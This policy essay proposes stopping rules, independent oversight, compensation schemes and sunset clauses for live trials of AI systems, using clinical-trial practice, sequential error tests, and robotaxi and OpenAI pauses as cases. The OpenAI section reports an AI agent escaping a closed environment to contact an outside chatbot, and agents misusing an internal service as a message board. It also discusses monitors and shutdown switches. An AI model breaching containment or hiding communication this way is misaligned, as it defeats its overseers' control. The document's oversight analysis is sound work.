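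Freedman objected to doctors agreeing not to see a trial's interim results. He argued that a doctor has a duty to find out what matters for her patient's treatment, so agreeing to this is like refusing to call the laboratory for a test result. The objection is much weaker if the committee promises to speak up as soon as the results would change an open-minded doctor's mind, because then someone is checking for her. It still holds if the committee privately concludes that one group is getting worse care but waits for the results to cross a statistical boundary. For this reason, most committees treat boundaries as guidelines and also consider side effects, data quality and results from other trials.

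The monitoring committee normally only gives advice. The steering committee of the British ECMO trial ended recruitment on its monitoring committee's advice. In the bowel cancer trial, the steering committee makes the final decision, but it must send the advice to the ethics committee and report if it does not follow the advice in full. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the protocol for a trial in teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease, also requires a sponsor that departs from the advice to explain why.

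Those running a trial can overrule advice to continue it as well as advice to stop it. When ten babies had entered the second phase of the Boston trial, Ware's team asked two newborn specialists and two statisticians to review it. The reviewers advised the team to resume assigning babies to standard care, because the evidence on deaths was not conclusive and ECMO might cause lasting harm, but the team refused. A sponsor with money at stake is more likely to overrule its advisers in order to keep a trial going. The duty to explain that decision to an ethics committee is useful only if the committee can then suspend the trial.

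## Stopping criteria for a live AI trial

Stopping boundaries in clinical trials apply to a comparison between two groups of patients. Most live AI trials have only one group, and the organizers mainly need to know whether serious errors are rare enough. They therefore have to base their stopping rule on a count of errors, which is often zero in a small trial.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI system handles 250 cases without a serious error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^250. Statisticians usually look for the highest p that keeps this chance at or above 5 percent. For a large number of cases, n, that value is about 3/n.

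The first phase of Utah's prescription trial has 250 patients. If the system handles all 250 cases without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1.2 percent. After 1,250 cases without an error, the total for the first two phases, the bound is about 0.24 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but the number of error-free cases alone isn't enough to establish that.

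A system that makes a serious error in 0.5 percent of cases has a 29 percent chance of handling 250 cases without a serious error. If four companies each tested such a system on 250 patients, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one could truthfully advertise that its system made no serious errors in testing.

Counting errors during a trial is impractical when the errors are very rare. Ruling out a fatal error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a fatal error. A regulator worried about such errors has to rely on other evidence, such as tests on old records, and on hard limits to what the system may do.

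### A test that can end at any case

Abraham Wald's method for factory inspectors suits this problem because it lets the organizers check the record after every case. They first choose a tolerable rate of serious errors and an unacceptable one, such as one and five per 1,000 cases. They also choose the chances of a wrong decision they will accept, such as a 5 percent chance of stopping a system that meets the tolerable rate and a 5 percent chance of passing one at the unacceptable rate. Choosing these four numbers is a judgment about how much harm officials will accept in exchange for a useful service, so officials should publish them before the trial starts.

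After each case, the organizers update the ratio of the record's probability at the unacceptable error rate to its probability at the acceptable rate. The ratio starts at 1. A serious error is five times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so each one multiplies the ratio by 5. A clean case is slightly less likely at the unacceptable rate (99.5 percent, compared with 99.9 percent), so each one multiplies the ratio by about 0.996.

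The trial stops if the ratio reaches 19, and the system passes if it falls to 1/19. The number 19 is 95 divided by 5, because a dangerous system should trigger a stop 95 percent of the time and an acceptable one 5 percent.

Each error multiplies the ratio by 5, and the trial stops if the ratio reaches 19, so a single error can't stop it. Two errors multiply the ratio by 25, but each clean case lowers it slightly. With two errors and 68 clean cases, the ratio is still just above 19, and one more clean case takes it below, so a second error stops the trial only if it comes by case 70. Three errors multiply the ratio by 125, and it takes 470 clean cases to bring it below 19. With no errors, the system passes after 734 cases, and each error adds about 401 clean cases to that requirement.

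| Serious errors so far | Trial stops if the latest error came by | System passes if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Case 734 |
| 1 | – | Case 1,137 |
| 2 | Case 70 | Case 1,539 |
| 3 | Case 472 | Case 1,941 |

By this standard, Utah's first 250 patients would take a flawless system about a third of the way to a pass.

The test stops a system at the tolerated rate only about 3 percent of the time, slightly less often than its design allows, because the error that takes the ratio past 19 usually takes it well past. But a system at the unacceptable rate handles about 800 cases on average before the test ends, and makes about four serious errors in that time. That may be tolerable if a serious error means a night in the hospital, but if it means a death, the trial should halt at the first one while somebody finds out what happened.

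Officials who worry more about passing a dangerous system can lower the accepted chance of doing so from 5 percent to 1 percent, which raises the number of clean cases needed for a pass from 734 to 1,136.

### Watching a system after it passes

If the organizers leave Wald's test running, good results from months earlier can delay the detection of a new fault. After 2,000 clean cases, the ratio is so low that the system could make six serious errors in a row without the ratio reaching 19. Since the 1950s, quality engineers have had a way to prevent this, which is to never let the ratio fall below 1. Two errors close together then raise the alarm, however long the clean run before them. However, even a good system will eventually set off a false alarm, so a long-running service needs a higher alarm level than a short trial.

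Statisticians have since developed methods for monitoring that has no planned end. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a family of them whose conclusions remain valid whenever, and for whatever reason, someone decides to stop. They work like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, case after case, that the system is worse than the tolerated rate. If the odds are fair and the system meets that rate, the chance that he ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent, no matter how often he counts his money. A regulator can likewise check the results every day under the same 5 percent limit, which Pocock's boundary would not allow.

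These methods still depend on measuring the right thing. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), a monitor may have little or no power to detect a change if the measure chosen beforehand is poorly suited to it. For instance, counting a chatbot's missed drug interactions won't reveal that it has stopped asking about pregnancy. The paper proposes a monitor that can adapt its measure as data arrive. That is attractive for early warnings, but a company under an exemption shouldn't be able to adapt the measure that decides whether its own trial stops. The mandatory stop should depend on a fixed measure, and people should use the adaptive one to decide where else to look.

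### Where the medical model breaks down

Unlike a drug, which stays the same throughout a trial, an AI system can change overnight if the company updates it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls a system that receives updates while in use a "moving target". *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tests a method meant to keep a language-model system's miss rate below 10 percent. After the researchers swapped in a smaller model, the miss rate averaged 9.9 percent when they recalibrated the method on fresh data, but 16.4 percent when they relied on the old model's scores.

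The simplest remedy is to restart the count at zero after every update, but a company that would lose 700 clean cases by fixing something has a reason not to, even when the fix would make patients safer. For small changes, the organizers could instead run the old and new versions on the last 1,000 stored cases, have physicians examine every case on which the two disagree, and keep the old count if the new version adds no serious error. Stored cases can't show whether the new version asks patients worse questions, so any update that changes the conversation should still restart the count.

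Another difference is that one fault can affect every user at once, whereas a tired doctor makes mistakes one patient at a time. If an AI system's list of drug interactions omits a common antibiotic, the system will miss the antibiotic's interactions in everyone who takes it. This also undermines the 3/n rule, which assumes independent cases. If none of the first 250 patients took the antibiotic, their results provide no evidence about this fault.

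Organizers should cap how many people the system can reach before anyone could notice a fault. If it handles 100 patients a day and an injury typically takes a week to show, 700 people will have been exposed to the fault by the time the first injury appears. To keep that number to 50, organizers must either accept about seven patients a day or detect the fault within half a day. The same reasoning led medical researchers to stagger the first doses of a new drug. Staggering is easier with software, since a company can send an update to a few users and wait before sending it to more.

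Harms can also appear late or go unreported in medicine, but clinical trials include scheduled visits at which staff ask patients about their health. Many live AI trials rely on complaints from users. If users report only one serious error in five, a system that makes five serious errors per 1,000 cases would appear to make one. That is the tolerated rate in the example, so the system would pass Wald's test about 97 percent of the time.

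Organizers of a live trial have to search for harm. In a prescription trial, they could call every patient after a month and check hospital records, and they should count a patient they can't reach as missing rather than healthy. Lending is harder because a bad loan may take years to fail, and an applicant whom the AI wrongly refused never gets to show that she would have repaid. A lender could learn about wrongful refusals by approving a small random sample of the people its system would refuse. Where true outcomes arrive late, organizers can track a substitute, such as how often a human reviewer overturns the system, but only if they later check that the substitute predicted the outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that nobody has yet applied the newer statistical methods to judging whether such evidence is sufficient for governance.

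Finally, users come to rely on the system, so stopping it is also harmful. When a drug trial ends, doctors can usually return to the standard treatment. But after an AI service has run for a year, the clinic may have laid off the nurse who handled refills, and a patient may have given up looking for a doctor. If the trial stops the day before the ranch worker's pills run out, the stopping rule has put him in danger.

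A trial needs a fallback that can take over the day the system is stopped, and the fallback's capacity should limit the size of the trial. If an AI system renews 90-day prescriptions for 3,000 patients, about 33 need a renewal each day, which one clinician can handle at ten minutes each. With 30,000 patients, the fallback needs about ten clinicians, and a company that hasn't arranged for them isn't ready to expand. The organizers should also rehearse by switching the system off for a day and checking that everyone still gets their pills.

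### Who stopped the system, and how fast

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has used its power to take self-driving cars off the road several times. The robotaxi companies it acted against in 2023 and 2026 held permits rather than exemptions, but their cases are still relevant to exempted trials because the companies were operating new AI systems among bystanders and a regulator had to decide when to intervene.

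On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath it, so it then started to pull over to the side of the road, its programmed fallback after a collision. This dragged her about 20 feet and injured her further.

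The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. Officials had met with Cruise the day after the crash, but they said the company didn't show them the part of the video with the dragging, and that they received the full recording ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm later hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In either case, a regulator that depends on a company for evidence can act only as fast as the company supplies it. Cruise halted its driverless cars in other states two days after the suspension, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

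The department moved much faster against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, in November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and that another appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol traffic break. Within days, on November 11, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". By Waymo's account, nobody had been hurt. The department let the company keep driving on city streets, where the evidence gave it less reason to worry.

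The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where the service had been available (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The public heard about the order six days late (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Road crews would have had good reason to want the news sooner.

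Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was also the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year. Cars had entered construction zones in May. The department imposed restrictions and the company made corrections, but the same thing happened again. The regulator was able to stop the cars both times, but the check on whether the first repair was good enough failed.

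OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how quickly an operator can stop an AI system, although they affected models still in training or testing, not a service in public use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the July attack on Hugging Face. The company immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

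In August the company also set a deadline for resolving security alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes pausing the default when the teams are uncertain.

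A real incident soon tested the rule. On September 20, an AI agent in a supposedly closed environment found a gap in the network's defenses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was in the most serious category, as unauthorized internet access presumably should be, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

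OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It also decided to start a new training run rather than continue training the model involved.

OpenAI has since built a central switch. According to the company's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the switch itself breaks down. This addresses the failure in September but would have helped less in July, when the company was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. An internal service that the agents were misusing as a message board crashed on July 4, and staff began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.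 According to Kahn, however, the company discovered the attack only on July 20.

| | Who stopped it | Time from incident to stop | What a restart required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The DMV in California, Cruise elsewhere | 22 days | Satisfying the DMV that the cars were safe |
| Waymo, November 2026 | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere | A few days | Showing the DMV that the corrections work |
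| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Under three hours | OpenAI's own checks and further red-teaming |

The operator can stop a system in minutes or hours because it has the data and the off switch. The regulator took days or weeks, but the company could not overrule it and had to convince it before returning. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from there to the public. The reviewers are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Many companies have less review than this, but none of these reviewers is independent of OpenAI in the way a clinical trial's monitoring committee is meant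 to be independent of its sponsor.

A live trial should therefore give the operator a duty to stop and leave the decision to restart to someone else.

### A model stopping clause

The following clause is for a trial like Utah's, in which an AI system renews prescriptions. It uses the two error rates from the worked example, and officials elsewhere would have to choose their own rates.

1. **Metric.** A physician who does not work for the company reviews every case within a day, without seeing the system's decision first. A serious error is a renewal that the physician believes could have led to hospital treatment, lasting injury or death. The company contacts every patient after 30 days and adds any serious injury that a renewal probably caused.
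2. **Threshold.** The trial stops at a second serious error within the first 70 cases, a third within 472 or a fourth within 874. It stops at once if a patient dies or goes to the hospital and the system may have contributed, or if one fault causes serious errors for two patients. It also stops if the company loses touch with more than a tenth of its patients. If the count has not settled the matter by case 1,275, the trial pauses until the monitoring committee decides.
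3. **Decision-maker.** The company must stop when the trial reaches a threshold, without asking anyone. An independent data monitoring committee and the regulator can each stop the trial earlier for any safety reason, and the company cannot overrule them.
4. **Deadline.** When an alert suggests that the trial has reached a threshold, the company has 30 minutes to prove a false alarm. If it can't, the system makes no further renewals. Clinicians take over the waiting patients the same day, and the company contacts everyone the fault may have affected within 24 hours.
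5. **Restart.** The company explains the cause in writing, shows on stored cases that the repair works, and lets outsiders try to reproduce the fault. The committee gives its advice and the regulator approves the restart in writing. The count returns to zero, with a lower daily cap on patients. A second stop for the same cause ends the trial.

The clause is stricter than the EU's AI Act about who decides whether testing continues. Article 60 lets a developer keep testing after a serious incident if the developer judges that it has reduced the danger. Under the clause, a trial also can't restart until the regulator responds, whereas a new trial in the EU can begin if the regulator doesn't reply. The written explanation has some support in the industry, as OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before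 continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run.

Reviewing every case daily is expensive and would remove much of the saving that makes an AI service attractive, but the expense is reasonable for the first thousand or so cases. If the system passes that stage, physicians could review a random sample, as Utah plans to do. They would then find errors more slowly, and the cap on patients would have to account for that delay.

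### False alarms

Critics of fixed thresholds object that bad luck will sometimes halt a useful system and deprive its users of a service that was helping them. They are right about crude thresholds. If a trial ended at the first serious error, a system with the tolerated rate of such errors would have a 52 percent chance of being stopped within 734 cases. Wald's test stops the same system about 3 percent of the time because it also counts the cases without errors.

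Officials cannot eliminate false alarms without making it more likely that a dangerous system continues. If they required a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the trial would stop only when the ratio reached 95, and two serious errors in the first two cases would not be enough to stop it. Monitoring can at least avoid alarms over tolerable changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested its monitor by switching a language model to questions on a different subject partway through. The monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs where the change was harmful and in none of the 192 where it was tolerable. These were exam questions with known answers, so the monitor could register each mistake immediately, which is rarely possible in a live trial.

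Waymo's safety record is a better argument for the critics than chance is. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November, the company found that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. If passengers barred from its freeway rides travel with human drivers instead, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. That risk is serious, and a regulator should estimate it before deciding how much to stop. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a construction closure, and the workers there get no benefit from a passenger's safer ride. The DMV stopped the dangerous part of the service and left the rest running. Regulators could likewise suspend one class of drugs in a prescription trial.

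A number fixed in advance can't anticipate everything, so the model clause lets its committee use judgment, as medical monitoring committees do, to stop a trial that has reached no threshold. Some would prefer to have experts judge every incident on its merits, but the clause does not let anyone continue a trial past a threshold. By then the company has money invested, officials have defended the program in public, and everyone can think of a reason why the latest error was unusual. If the alarm was false, the company can show that during the pause, while patients receive care through the fallback.

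## Review, compensation and the end of a trial

A company shouldn't be able to start a trial, or restart a halted one, on its own authority. The obvious candidates to judge a proposed exemption are a research review board, the regulator for the field, and a government office that exists to promote innovation.

| | Independence | Expertise | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | No stake in the product, but the sponsor may pay its fees | Consent and risks to participants; seldom software or licensing law | Can block a study that needs its approval, but cannot waive a law |
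| Sectoral regulator | Answers for harm in its field; may be under pressure to support growth | The hazard and the reasons for the rule | Strong, unless another body can overrule it |
| Innovation office | Success means more products on the market | AI and new businesses; depends on others to understand the hazard | Has the power but little reason to use it |

Under the Common Rule, a hospital's managers may not approve a study that its review board has refused, though they may cancel one that the board has approved. But boards vary in quality, and some are businesses that charge for their reviews. In 2009, investigators for the US Congress sent three of these commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two refused it and one approved it.

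Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is an example of a sectoral regulator with wide discretion. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a panel of its senior decision-makers accepts or rejects each application that passes a first check, and companies cannot appeal. Supporters of exemptions worry that such officials reject too many applications, because people blame a regulator for an injury from a product it allowed but hardly ever for the absence of a product it rejected. This bias is real, but governments are now pushing regulators in the other direction. A planned British law, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would make regulators give growth more weight without undermining their core objectives, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

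The same bill would let ministers suspend legislation for sandbox tests, and the government wants the powers ready for use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). One of the planned sandboxes is for AI. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a proposal from Britain's technology ministry, leaves open who would run it. The ministry expects a single government lab to be better at anticipating new uses of AI, and regulators to be better at supervising tests in heavily regulated fields. It justifies the lab by the investment participants would attract and the speed at which sandboxes get products to market. An office that measures its success this way has a reason to approve applications, even if its staff are honest.

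The regulator should therefore make the decision, because it knows what the rule is for and will have to deal with the consequences. If a trial exposes people to more than minimal risk, a review board should also have to approve it. The innovation office could help companies apply and demand written reasons for a refusal, but it should not have the power to overrule one, which the SANDBOX Act would give the White House's science office. Both bodies can review the same application at once to reduce the delay that companies will object to, and a deadline can require them to explain any further delay without approving the application automatically.

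### Evidence from financial sandboxes

The FCA opened its sandbox in 2016. By the end of 2023 it had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27 percent, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). It accepted 16 of 52 in the year to March 2025 and 14 of 142 the following year.

The FCA's rejection of nine applicants in ten is weak evidence of how carefully it weighs danger. The most common reasons for refusal, in its *Theme 4*, were that the company did not need the support (59 percent) or that its idea was not genuinely innovative (58 percent). Those criteria identify companies that would benefit from the program, and they have little to do with customer safety. The FCA also attributes the latest fall in its acceptance rate to a surge in applications and to companies using its other services.

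Companies surveyed by Deloitte and an industry body said acceptance into the sandbox was a "badge of honour" and gave them more credibility with customers and investors, FF News reports. A place in a sandbox is thus worth money, and customers may mistake it for a certificate of safety. About 90 percent of the companies that tested products in the first group went on toward a wider launch, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. That rate alone doesn't show whether the FCA chose well or the tests were easy to pass. The FCA presented the sandbox's first year as a success on the grounds that it had saved companies time and money.

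This suggests that a sandbox's operator should not be the only judge of the results, especially if the operator also chose the companies. It does not show that the FCA let dangerous products through.

### Why the right to sue may not be enough

Review before a trial can make it harder to get compensation afterwards. An injured participant who sues for negligence must usually prove that the researchers owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. In *Just compensation*, Henry, Larkin and Pike (2015) describe a growing consensus that researchers who follow the federal rules and satisfy the review board have met their duty of care. A company that kept to its agreement with the state could make a similar argument, and a more thorough review would make that argument more persuasive.

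Causation is also hard to prove, because many participants were already ill and the defendant can blame the illness. A well-run trial can injure someone even when nobody was careless. The few participants who win usually have evidence of defective consent, a conflict of interest or fraud. Henry and colleagues call the system a "litigation lottery".

An injured person may also not know whom to sue, as in Utah's trial. The British consumer group Which? supports an economy-wide sandbox but warns in *DSIT consultation on proposed AI Growth Lab* that redress across several sectors could become too complex for consumers. Even a patient who sues the right company and wins may not be paid if the company has spent its investors' money and closed.

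Utah's contract with Doctronic and the EU's Article 60 both leave injured people to rely on ordinary liability law, while the Right to Try Act removes most liability. Lawsuits are still worth preserving because they can force a company to hand over documents and let a jury punish recklessness, which a compensation scheme doesn't do. But they work best for people with serious injuries and clear proof against a defendant that can pay.

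### Schemes that pay without a lawsuit

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), requires each member state to have a system that compensates participants for damage resulting from a trial. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent, and must suit the nature and extent of the risk. For low-risk trials of treatments already in ordinary use, existing cover can be enough. *Damage compensation* (2020), an article of the EU's medical device rules, imposes the same duty for studies of devices, which can include AI software, but neither law covers an AI hiring tool.

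The regulation leaves the details to national law. German law requires insurance that pays even if nobody else is liable, with at least €500,000 available for each death or permanent disability.

The EU duty protects only the "subject" of a trial. Lawmakers have considered extending it to third parties and the environment. GDV, the German insurers' association, opposes this and argues that lawmakers must define the terms more clearly if they go ahead. Its concern is understandable, because insurers can count a trial's participants but not its bystanders. In many AI trials, however, bystanders are the people who most need cover.

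The United States imposes no such duty. If a study involves more than minimal risk, the consent form must state whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but it may state that neither is. Henry and colleagues report that more than half of the American research institutions in one survey offered no free care or other compensation, and that fewer than 5 percent promised it unconditionally. The University of Washington, one of the exceptions, provides healthy volunteers with up to $250,000 of treatment at its own facilities and up to $10,000 for out-of-pocket expenses.

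In 2011 the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues concluded that participants should not have to pay for the treatment of injuries caused by research. Its international advisers wanted it to recommend a compensation system, but it instead recommended that the government quickly study whether a national system was needed and, if so, run a pilot. It also asked the government to publish its reasons for changing or keeping its policy, because officials had never clearly answered similar recommendations from earlier commissions. John Arras, a philosopher on the commission, called the government "a real outlier" in a University of Virginia article. Asking for more data was defensible, since nobody knew how many people were injured in research each year. But injured participants were left to bear the cost while the question remained unsettled, and Henry and colleagues still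 found little progress four years later.

Henry and colleagues propose that every sponsor or research institution buy insurance or set money aside, and appoint an administrator to judge claims. Compensation would cover medical care, lost wages, disability and death, whether or not anyone was at fault. An injured person could sue instead, but not after accepting an offer. They argue that people who benefit from a shared enterprise owe something to those injured in it. Some earlier advisers thought patients who joined a study in the hope of getting better had a weaker claim than healthy volunteers. Henry and colleagues reply that a soldier's reasons for enlisting don't affect his veteran's benefits. The same reasoning applies to someone who uses a trial chatbot for her own convenience, because the state and the company are still using her case to learn something for others.

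Britain has gone furthest in providing compensation for accidents caused by self-driving cars. *Automated vehicles* (2022) describes the insurance part of a 2018 act, under which the insurer must compensate passengers, pedestrians and anyone else who suffers damage if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It may refuse to cover an insured person who knowingly made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install a critical update, but it must still pay an injured pedestrian. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that the aim is to spare injured people a long and expensive claim against the manufacturer.

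The British rule applies only to cars on an official list, and only while they need no human monitoring. It would therefore not cover live trials that use a safety operator, like the one in which a test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Ordinary motor insurance rules would still apply, but the victim's family would generally have to show that someone was at fault.

### One injury under three schemes

Suppose a chatbot renews a woman's blood-pressure drug without asking about dizziness. The drug has begun to lower her blood pressure too far, and she faints on the stairs and breaks her hip. Her treatment costs $60,000 and she loses $30,000 in wages.

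If suing is her only way to get compensation, she or her health insurer pays the hospital first. She might win the full $90,000 some years later. After paying her lawyer a third and her expert witnesses $25,000, she would have $35,000 left, which is less than the hospital bill. Many lawyers would not take the case.

Under trial insurance on the German model, the company's insurer pays once she shows that the trial probably caused the fall, and she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The third scheme applies the British rule for cars to prescribing. The chatbot's insurer pays her first, then argues with the developer and the pharmacy about who should have caught the problem.

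| | Lawsuit only | Trial insurance | Insurer pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must show | Carelessness and causation | That the trial caused the injury | That the chatbot caused the injury |
| Who pays first | She or her health insurer | The trial's insurer | The chatbot's insurer |
| When she is compensated | After a settlement or judgment | When the insurer accepts her claim | When the insurer accepts her claim |
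| Who bears the final cost | The company, if she wins and it can pay | Mainly the insurer, through the company's premiums | Whoever was at fault, if the insurer can prove it |
| If she faints while driving and hits a cyclist | He must find someone to sue | He is not a participant, so he isn't covered | He can claim too |

Causation is still hard to establish under all three schemes, because the patient's doctor might have renewed the same pills, and the insurer could argue that she would have fallen anyway. A fair test is whether a competent clinician who talked to her would probably have noticed the dizziness. The company holds the record of what the chatbot asked, so it should have to give her a copy. If the record is missing, the insurer should pay.

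### The cost to small companies

Compulsory insurance may favor already dominant firms, because large companies can afford compensation much more easily than start-ups. Regulation generally burdens small firms more. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures in which the smallest British firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. Patients also lose if the insurance requirement keeps a good product out of a trial.

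Experience with medical trials suggests that compensating people for injuries is affordable. Henry and colleagues note that in one EU country, 14 claims over nine years cost €43,000 in total, while the insurance cost about €235,000. Small companies can fairly complain about paying more than five euros in premiums for each euro that reached an injured person. These figures justify looking for a cheaper way to provide cover, such as a shared fund, but they are a poor reason to provide none, since injured people would then bear the cost themselves.

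Each company could contribute to the fund according to the number of people in its trial and the danger to them. A flat fee would be simpler, but a careless company would then pay no more than a careful one. Since the public gains knowledge from a trial, the state could reasonably pay part of a small company's share.

These figures come from drug trials, but one software fault can injure many people at once. Insurance of $5 million would pay for about 55 injuries like the broken hip. If a single fault could cause 200 such injuries, the company needs more insurance or fewer patients. A start-up that can afford only a little insurance can still run a small trial.

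### What the organizers owe at the end

British government guidance from July 2026 describes a sandbox in nine steps, from finding a legal obstacle to selling the product widely. The steps include publishing the findings and possibly changing the law, but not telling customers what happened to them or compensating anyone. The guidance is a pamphlet for businesses, so the law itself may require more. The technology ministry has also promised that consumers' rights to redress will not change.

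Companies must publish the results of failed trials as well as successful ones. If six of eight companies testing similar prescription systems give up after poor results, and only the other two publish their good ones, a legislator will think the problem is easier than it is. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation therefore requires a summary of results within a year of a trial's end, whatever the outcome, along with a version for laypeople. Companies in AI trials will object that rivals could learn from their mistakes, but they can keep the system's design secret and still publish the number of errors, how serious they were and why the trial ended.

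The company also needs to tell the people affected directly that the trial is over, whether it revealed a fault that could have harmed them, and how to make a claim. This includes people who never used the system, such as rejected job applicants. The duty has to continue after the trial ends, since someone may discover months later that the system gave bad advice during it. This duty conflicts with the sensible rule that testers should delete personal data quickly. One solution is to keep contact details separately, for this purpose only, until the time for claims has passed.

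People may also have come to depend on the system. In 2010 the company NeuroVista began a trial in Australia of a brain implant that warned people with epilepsy of likely seizures. One of the 15 participants, Rita Leggett, relied on it so much that she and her husband tried to buy it when the company ran out of money. She had to have it removed against her wishes. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main international statement on research ethics, now requires researchers to arrange before a trial what will happen afterwards to participants who still need a treatment that helped them. A company testing an AI service should likewise set aside money for a handover before it enrolls anyone, because it may have none left if the business fails.

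Finally, the government has to decide whether to restore, amend or repeal the rule, and it should publish its reasons. DSIT wants successful pilots to lead to permanent changes that let all British businesses use proven AI. It is considering letting ministers make those changes through secondary legislation, which gets less parliamentary scrutiny than an ordinary act. DSIT also wants to spare companies a "cliff-edge" when a pilot ends, which is reasonable, but a pilot shows only that a system was safe when selected companies used it under close supervision and with a limit on users. If the government makes a change permanent, it should keep the conditions that made the trial safe or explain why other companies can do without them.

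### How a trial becomes permanent

In March 2020, as a pandemic measure, the US Drug Enforcement Administration let clinicians prescribe controlled drugs by video to patients they had never examined in person. Officials extended the exemption in May 2023, October 2023 and November 2024. The extensions may well have been right, but each one made the next harder to refuse, because many patients had come to rely on video appointments and ending the exemption would have cut some of them off.

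An exempted AI trial can develop in the same way. Users and clinics come to rely on the service, and the company hires staff and lobbyists to defend it. Restoring the rule then looks like a new restriction, although nobody has shown that removing it was safe. The SANDBOX Act would reinforce this by making renewal the normal outcome for up to ten years. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The word "unfettered" in the paper's full title goes too far, because federal statutes would stay in force, but the criticism is fair about renewals.

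A sunset clause, which ends a legal measure on a fixed date unless someone acts to continue it, can prevent this if it is specific enough. It should first limit what is suspended. A draft AI bill published by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, suspends the provisions identified in a sandbox "but no further". The clause also needs a timetable. For a twelve-month trial of 90-day prescriptions, it could look like this:

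| Month | What the clause requires |
|---|---|
| 9 | Independent evaluators publish the results so far, including failures |
| 10 | The company may apply for a single renewal of up to a year, and must name a question that the first trial could not answer |
| 11 | The regulator and the review board publish their decision and reasons; if they don't respond, the answer is no |
| 12 | The exemption ends, the old rule applies again without a vote, and clinicians take over the renewals |
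| 15 | The last prescriptions run out, and the company has told every patient the outcome |
| 27 | The period for claims ends, except for injuries that nobody could have discovered by then |

The company's duties to compensate people, warn them and keep records must continue after the exemption ends. Otherwise, the company could escape these duties by letting the trial expire.

Supporters of exemptions can object that patients suffer under a strict deadline if the legislature is slow. If the chatbot has proved safe but lawmakers haven't yet changed the licensing rule, the ranch worker loses a service that works. The clause could let the company keep serving existing patients for a few more months, under the same supervision, while the legislature decides. The company should not be able to enroll new patients or advertise during that time. The ranch worker would still get his pills, and the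 company would have a reason to want a decision soon.
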